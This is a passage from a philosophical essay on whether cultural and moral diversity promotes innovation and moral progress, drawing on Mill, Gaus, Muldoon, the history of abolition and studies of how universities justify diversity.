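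Nobody knows whether the world has too much contact or too little. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that there is probably a best level, but they think real societies are still below it. They point out that even people in a crowded city know only a tiny fraction of its inhabitants, while everyone in a laboratory group can watch everyone else. This difference is a good reason not to apply the experiment directly to countries. But Derex and Boyd suggest that the effect of contact depends on whether ideas spread between groups more slowly than groups produce them, and an idea can spread quickly even if most people never meet. A new phone design reaches every continent within months, so manufacturers may all settle on it before anyone develops an alternative. Ways of caring for old people spread much more slowly, so more contact would probably still help there.

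Separation can also lead to conflict, a risk the students in the game didn't face because they had nothing to fight over. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that this risk is greatest when people believe that one group can gain only at another's expense. They suggest relying on people who can connect the groups, such as those who speak both languages or know both fields. Exchange doesn't always require people to become alike. A translator, for example, can explain a Korean farming method to Brazilians without either group giving up its language.

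### Partly separate, partly in touch

The evidence therefore gives some support to a world of partly separate groups that trade, travel and translate, at least when a problem is hard and its solution draws on several lines of work. Mill describes Europe in similar terms. The evidence doesn't support either preserving cultures as they are or mixing them completely. People who seal off their culture to protect it give others no new ideas to combine with their own, and they miss what others could teach them. Heyd notes that, viewed globally, cultures survive and develop only through mutual influence, conflict and "cultural trade". Complete mixing allows the most exchange at first, but it may leave people with fewer new ideas to exchange later.

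The separate groups don't need to be cultures in the usual sense either. The students in Montpellier had no inherited differences that mattered to the game. They came to differ by working apart for half of it, and two laboratories in the same city could do so by not sharing their work for a year. Old cultures do have an advantage, since no laboratory can reproduce what the BaYaka have learned over generations in the forest. But someone who cares only about innovation would not object if an old culture disappeared and new groups supplied equally useful differences.

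The best amount of separation also depends on how soon people need an answer. In the first half of the remedy game, the fully connected groups were ahead. If a real virus were spreading and a fairly good remedy this month would save more lives than an excellent one in ten years, researchers should immediately share everything they know.

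## If variety brings innovation, does that make it morally good?

A team that finds a vaccine a month sooner may save thousands of lives, so it is tempting to think that whatever makes people more inventive is morally good. For cultures, the argument goes like this:

1. A society with more cultures has more varied viewpoints.
2. More varied viewpoints lead to more innovation.
3. Innovation makes people's lives better.
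4. Whatever makes people's lives better is morally good.
5. Therefore, cultural variety is morally good.

The evidence for the first two steps is mixed, because people from different cultures often think alike and varied teams do better only on some problems. An argument with several uncertain steps is also less certain than any single step. If each of the first three steps held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all three would hold in only about 51%.

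### Better at what?

The third step is believable as a claim about averages. Sewers, fertiliser and vaccines are a large part of why far fewer children die today than two centuries ago. But the same person can invent good things and terrible ones. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and the resulting fertiliser helps feed billions of people. He also directed Germany's first large gas attack in the First World War.

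Varied viewpoints could have helped with either project. The solvers in Hong and Page's model look for higher points on a ring, and the heights could measure how many people a gas kills. Patrick Shin thought it absurd to care whether a gang of bank robbers is racially diverse. Diverse skills would matter a great deal to the robbers, who need a driver as well as a safe-cracker, but would be bad for everyone else.

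The fourth step leaves out who benefits. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, separated cotton from its seeds far faster than people could by hand. Cotton cloth became cheaper for millions of buyers, and American planters used many more slaves to grow the crop. Few people would call this a moral success just because the buyers outnumbered the slaves.

The people whose distinct culture led to an invention may also gain nothing from it. If a company developed a drug from one of the BaYaka's medicinal plants, patients and shareholders would benefit, but the BaYaka might not unless a law or a contract gave them a share. So the argument needs a further premise, that the society puts its inventions to good use and shares the benefits fairly, which having many cultures doesn't guarantee.

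Even with this premise, the argument supports variety only as a means. Suppose a country with ten cultures produces 100 useful inventions a year. If it would produce 95 with one culture and a better mix of professions, having ten cultures yields only five more than that alternative. If it would produce 100 either way, innovation is no reason to prefer ten cultures to one. This is realistic, since creativity in teams was more closely related to differences in education and jobs than to demographic differences.

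Only this reason for variety would no longer apply, and people might still need many ways of life to find one that suits them. There is also reason for caution, because a country can't bring back a lost culture if it later needs that culture's ideas, whereas it can train more chemists at any time.

### Could variety improve morality itself?

A more ambitious argument is that variety helps people find better moral ideas. It doesn't need the premise that people use their inventions well, because a moral improvement is good by definition.

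Mill's experiments of living are the classic example. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) recounts that in 1991 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson used Mill's own life to explain how such an experiment could test a conception of the good. Mill's father brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that pleasures differ in amount but not in kind. At twenty Mill became depressed, and Bentham's theory could neither explain the depression nor cure it. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* describes how reading Wordsworth helped him recover and persuaded him that a good life requires cultivating one's character and feelings. On Anderson's account, a conception of the good should help people understand why their lives went wrong and why they recovered, and Bentham's failed to do this for Mill.

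Mill's upbringing was a poorly controlled test of Bentham's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Mill thought his training had been too strictly intellectual and had neglected his emotional needs. So the fault may have been in his upbringing and not in the theory, and a child with more friends might have grown into a contented follower of Bentham. We need to see many different lives to learn more than what suits one person, which is a reason to want variety.

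Whole communities can also be experiments. In the early nineteenth century, the industrialist Robert Owen gave the workers of New Lanark, a Scottish mill village, better houses and schooling, and let children study before they started work. The village was very profitable, and Owen declared his principles "universal, and applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances". But he was judging his own experiment. Schliesser observes that Owen cared more about order and discipline than about the workers' autonomy, so a worker who wanted to form her own opinions might have judged it differently.

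In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that people are more likely to correct their moral biases if everyone affected by a social experiment can help design and interpret it. In her example, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried out systems of free labour after slavery ended, and the freed people contested the terms. A planter might have judged such a system by how much sugar it produced, while a freed woman would also have asked whether she could refuse the work.

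### The first abolitionists

Nguyen and Bailey (2025), in *Outline of “Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor”*, suggest that it may be good for people to disagree about moral goals, and not just to divide up the work towards a goal they share. For example, when a student plagiarises an essay, one teacher wants to report and punish him, while another wants to talk to him and give him a second chance. They survey possible arguments for having both kinds of teacher, without claiming that any is conclusive.

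One of these arguments comes from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, who pointed out that if all scientists worked on the theory with the most evidence, nobody would pursue the less likely ones. Suppose one approach to a disease has a 60% chance of working and another has a 30% chance, independently of the first, and five researchers are enough to try either. If all ten researchers try the first approach, their chance of success is 60%. If they split evenly, it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%. Likewise, a society may benefit if some people explore unusual moral ideas, even though most of those ideas will be mistaken. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, which reports Bailey and Nguyen's case, gives the first abolitionists as an example of people whose unusual idea was right.

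The history fits the argument fairly well. Brown's *Making Sense of Moral Change* describes a small group that formed in the late 1780s to persuade the British authorities to abolish the slave trade. Many of them were Quakers, a religious minority with its own customs, so a distinct culture helped to supply a moral idea that most of the country lacked. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts the petitions and the boycott of slave-grown sugar that followed, as well as the resistance of enslaved people. Britain abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. The campaign also changed the minds of people who had taken part in the trade. John Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade when he captained slave ships. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* notes that he came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had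 begun to challenge it seriously.

But enslaved people had known all along that slavery was wrong, without Quakers telling them, and the people in power had ignored them. The example therefore supports listening to everyone at least as much as it supports having a wide range of opinions. It was also chosen with hindsight. Moral exploration helps only if people can tell good new ideas from bad ones. The eugenicists of the early twentieth century, like the abolitionists, thought they were ahead of their time, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws they inspired.

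### The sluice keepers

The problem solvers in Hong and Page's model can always recognise an improvement because they all rank the solutions the same way, whereas people who differ morally often rank them differently.

Suppose that Ada and Ben, who worked well together in the earlier example, take turns running the sluice that waters a dry valley. Until now the strongest families have taken whatever they wanted, which both keepers consider unjust. Ada would give every household the same amount of water, while Ben would divide it in proportion to each family's land. Both think either rule would be better than the old system, so they agree to end it. But Ada then divides the water equally on her days, and Ben switches to dividing it by land on his.

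The political philosopher Gerald Gaus discusses this kind of difficulty in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures possible societies as a landscape in which the more just ones are higher up. People can judge societies similar to their own fairly well but very different ones poorly, so they may stop at the top of a low hill. People with a different perspective can help them find a higher one.

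Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, illustrates this with a manufacturer considering five versions of a product. One team tries them in order, finds the third worse than the second and the fourth worse still, and settles on the second. Another team classifies the products differently and sees the fifth as a small change from the second, so it tries the fifth next and finds it much better.

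The first team benefits only if it agrees that the fifth version is better. Gaus thinks this is too much to assume about most moral and political questions, because people who classify the world differently may also value it differently. So the people who are best able to show us an unfamiliar kind of society may be the least likely to agree with us about whether it is just. His book therefore defends an open society that "forsakes a collective ideal of justice", in a phrase quoted by Neufeld and Watson, in *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*

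People with no common ideal may still need common rules. Gaus describes two situations they might be in, and the table shows both for the sluice keepers. Each cell gives Ada's ranking of the outcome, then Ben's.

| What happens | Each would rather follow their own principle | Each would rather share a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow Ada's rule | 1st, 4th | 1st, 2nd |
| Both follow Ben's rule | 4th, 1st | 2nd, 1st |
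| Each follows their own rule | 2nd, 2nd | 3rd, 3rd |
| Each follows the other's rule | 3rd, 3rd | 4th, 4th |

In the middle column, each keeper does better by following their own principle whatever the other does, so the quarrel continues. In the right-hand column, each thinks justice depends on having a rule they both follow. They can settle on either rule, and then neither has a reason to abandon it. Gaus thinks people are more likely to be in this second situation if they care a lot about having a common rule and don't find the other person's rule too unjust.

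This explains how people who disagree can live together, but it doesn't show that their disagreement improves anyone's morals. Ada and Ben may settle on the less just of the two rules. The only change they both recognised as progress was ending the old system.

They could agree on that because they shared the principle that the strong may not simply take from the weak. A shared moral core may therefore provide part of the common standard that moral exploration needs. Newton, for instance, could condemn the slave trade by applying the religion he already had. But the principles cultures share are mostly prohibitions and broad rules, which don't settle whether the keepers should divide the water equally or by land.

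People may also accept the same principle but classify a case differently, as in Gaus's example of abortion. Many opponents of abortion believe that an embryo has a soul, while defenders use a conception of a person that doesn't involve souls. Both sides can agree that killing persons is wrong and still disagree just as much about abortion. Gaus divides a moral perspective into six elements, including standards, categories and predictions. If there were ten reasonable positions on each, and people could combine them freely, there would be a million reasonable perspectives, and complete agreement on standards would still leave 100,000. But people with different perspectives can still agree on particular questions, since a yes-or-no question has only two answers, and nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong.

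### Is the discomfort worth it?

The philosopher Ryan Muldoon doesn't think people have to agree on a standard first. As Schliesser explains, Muldoon extended Mill's idea in 2015 to large social experiments, which can test conceptions of justice as well as of a good life. In his view, societies never reach a final justification, but they keep making discoveries through "a permanent competition of perspectives". The valley could try equal shares for three years and shares by land for the next three, then decide again. The farmers might learn something neither keeper expected, for example that equal shares leave the largest wheat fields dry and make bread more expensive for everyone.

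A reader commenting on Schliesser's essay doubts that experiments can settle what is good. He thinks they can show which means work only after people have agreed on the goal. This is a little too strong, because people sometimes change their goals after trying to live by them, as Mill did. But they may also keep their goals, as Ada would if she looked at the dry fields and still thought equality mattered more.

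Muldoon (2018), in *The Paradox of Diversity*, adds that the benefits of diversity come partly from the discomfort it causes. In one experiment he cites, racially mixed mock juries deliberated more, considered more of the facts and made fewer errors. Perhaps people prepare their reasons more carefully when they expect someone to disagree. Muldoon therefore opposes Robert Putnam's proposal that diverse societies build a new, broader "we", because he thinks this would remove the differences that produce the benefits. He thinks people have to choose between an easier, more uniform society and a more productive, diverse one.

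The choice is probably less stark than that. Some of Muldoon's evidence for higher productivity comes from McKinsey, whose results Green and Hand couldn't reproduce. People who share an identity also don't have to think alike. Scientists, for example, regard each other as colleagues but spend much of their time trying to prove each other wrong.

### Should anyone go on disagreeing?

If moral experiments succeed and everyone comes to accept the right answer, moral variety may no longer be necessary. Zollman likewise recommends only temporary diversity in science. Hardly anyone thinks the world would be better today if a few people still sincerely defended slavery. Mill worried that people hold even a true belief lifelessly if nobody challenges it, but he also thought they could imagine opponents if they had no real ones.

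Nguyen and Bailey distinguish three views of moral diversity. It might be an obstacle to overcome, the best arrangement for people with limited minds, or an ideal. The argument from exploration supports only the second view, since people who already knew everything about morality would have nothing left to explore.

Nguyen and Bailey support the third view by suggesting that some good qualities exclude each other. Nguyen recalls two advisers in graduate school, one blunt and the other sensitive to a student's mood. A student who needed an honest verdict could go to the first, and one who was feeling low could go to the second. It would be hard for one person to be reliably both. The example is persuasive, but the advisers needn't have disagreed about anything. Both could have believed that students need honesty and kindness, with each adviser providing one and relying on the other adviser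 for the rest.

Gaus's better reason for wanting disagreement to last is that circumstances change. He compares a society with only one set of moral views to a monoculture, which can do very well in one environment and collapse in another. He suggests that rules against sex outside marriage may have served important purposes before antibiotics and effective contraception, though they restricted freedom. Because nineteenth-century dissenters had already argued for more freedom, other people had an alternative when medicine improved. This is a good argument about rules whose purpose depends on circumstances, like those for sharing water, but it doesn't apply to slavery, which is wrong in any circumstances.

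In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Schwitzgebel goes further and argues that moral disagreement is good for its own sake. He sees no reason to make an exception for ethics, because many moral questions have no single best answer and people's moral values are connected to the rest of their lives, so a farmer and a civil rights lawyer will care about different things.

One reader replies with the case of a bystander who can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley. If there is a right answer about whether to pull it, can anyone in good faith hope that some people will get it wrong? Schwitzgebel's first reason answers this objection only for questions with no right answer. For other questions, the value of varied opinions must be weighed against the harm of people acting on mistaken ones. If diversity has only the small weight that Baum and Owe give it, the harm will usually outweigh it.

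### Valuing minorities for their usefulness

Even if variety does bring innovation, it is uncomfortable to defend the presence of minorities by what they do for everyone else. In 1978 four American universities, including Harvard and Stanford, told the Supreme Court that their purpose in considering race in admissions was "not only or even primarily to confer benefits upon members of minorities". Their main argument was that minority students served educational objectives. A minority student might reasonably wonder whether she would still have a place if those objectives changed.

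*How university diversity rationales inform student preferences and outcomes* (Starck, Sinclair and Shelton, 2021), which quotes this brief, reports experiments on how people react to such reasons. Americans read statements from imaginary universities, one saying that diversity enriches students' intellectual experience and prepares them to excel, and another saying that diversity is about justice. In two experiments, 75% and 61% of white participants preferred to attend the university that gave the first reason. A further experiment added a third statement, about a diverse curriculum, and asked 179 white and 171 Black participants to rate how positively they felt about each university on a five-point scale.

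| Participants | Useful reason | Moral reason | Diverse curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.59 |
| Black | 3.78 | 3.98 | 3.66 |

White participants liked the useful reason best, and Black participants liked the moral reason best. But both groups gave the useful reason the same average rating, so these figures don't show that Black participants resented it. The two groups differed mainly in how they rated the appeal to justice.

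Other research found more direct signs of discomfort. For *The business case for diversity backfires*, researchers randomly assigned job seekers from underrepresented groups to read that an employer values diversity either because it helps the company perform or because it is a matter of fairness. Those who read about performance expected to feel less at home in the company, which in turn predicted less interest in joining it.

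Starck and colleagues also examined the websites of 188 universities and found that 56% justified diversity more by its usefulness and 34% more on moral grounds. At universities that used little moral language, each additional point on a four-point scale of language about usefulness went with a graduation rate for Black students about 2.7 percentage points lower. White students' graduation rates showed no such pattern. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a relation at least that strong about 7% of the time. The researchers doubt that the statements themselves cause the difference, and think the statements reflect how much attention a university pays to racial disadvantage.

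One reply to the objection is that people can value something both as a means and as an end. Kant forbids treating people merely as means, so a patient may rely on her doctor's skill as long as she also respects him as a person. Similarly, a university can value what its minority students contribute and still think that justice requires admitting them.

Stating both reasons isn't enough, though. Starck and colleagues suggest that universities value diversity for a more balanced mix of reasons, partly to maximise their appeal. But a university that mentions justice only to attract applicants is still thinking about diversity's usefulness. Baum and Owe similarly note that some conservationists recommend appealing to the intrinsic value of species because the appeal is persuasive, but its persuasiveness has no bearing on whether species have that value. A better test is what the university would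 do if new research found that mixed classes learn no more than others. If it would lose interest in its minority students, it values them only as a means.

The reply also applies better to people than to variety. An employer in Brazil can respect a Korean engineer as an end without believing that a mixture of cultures is good in itself, or even useful. She deserves a fair hearing even if the company already employs ten people who think exactly as she does.
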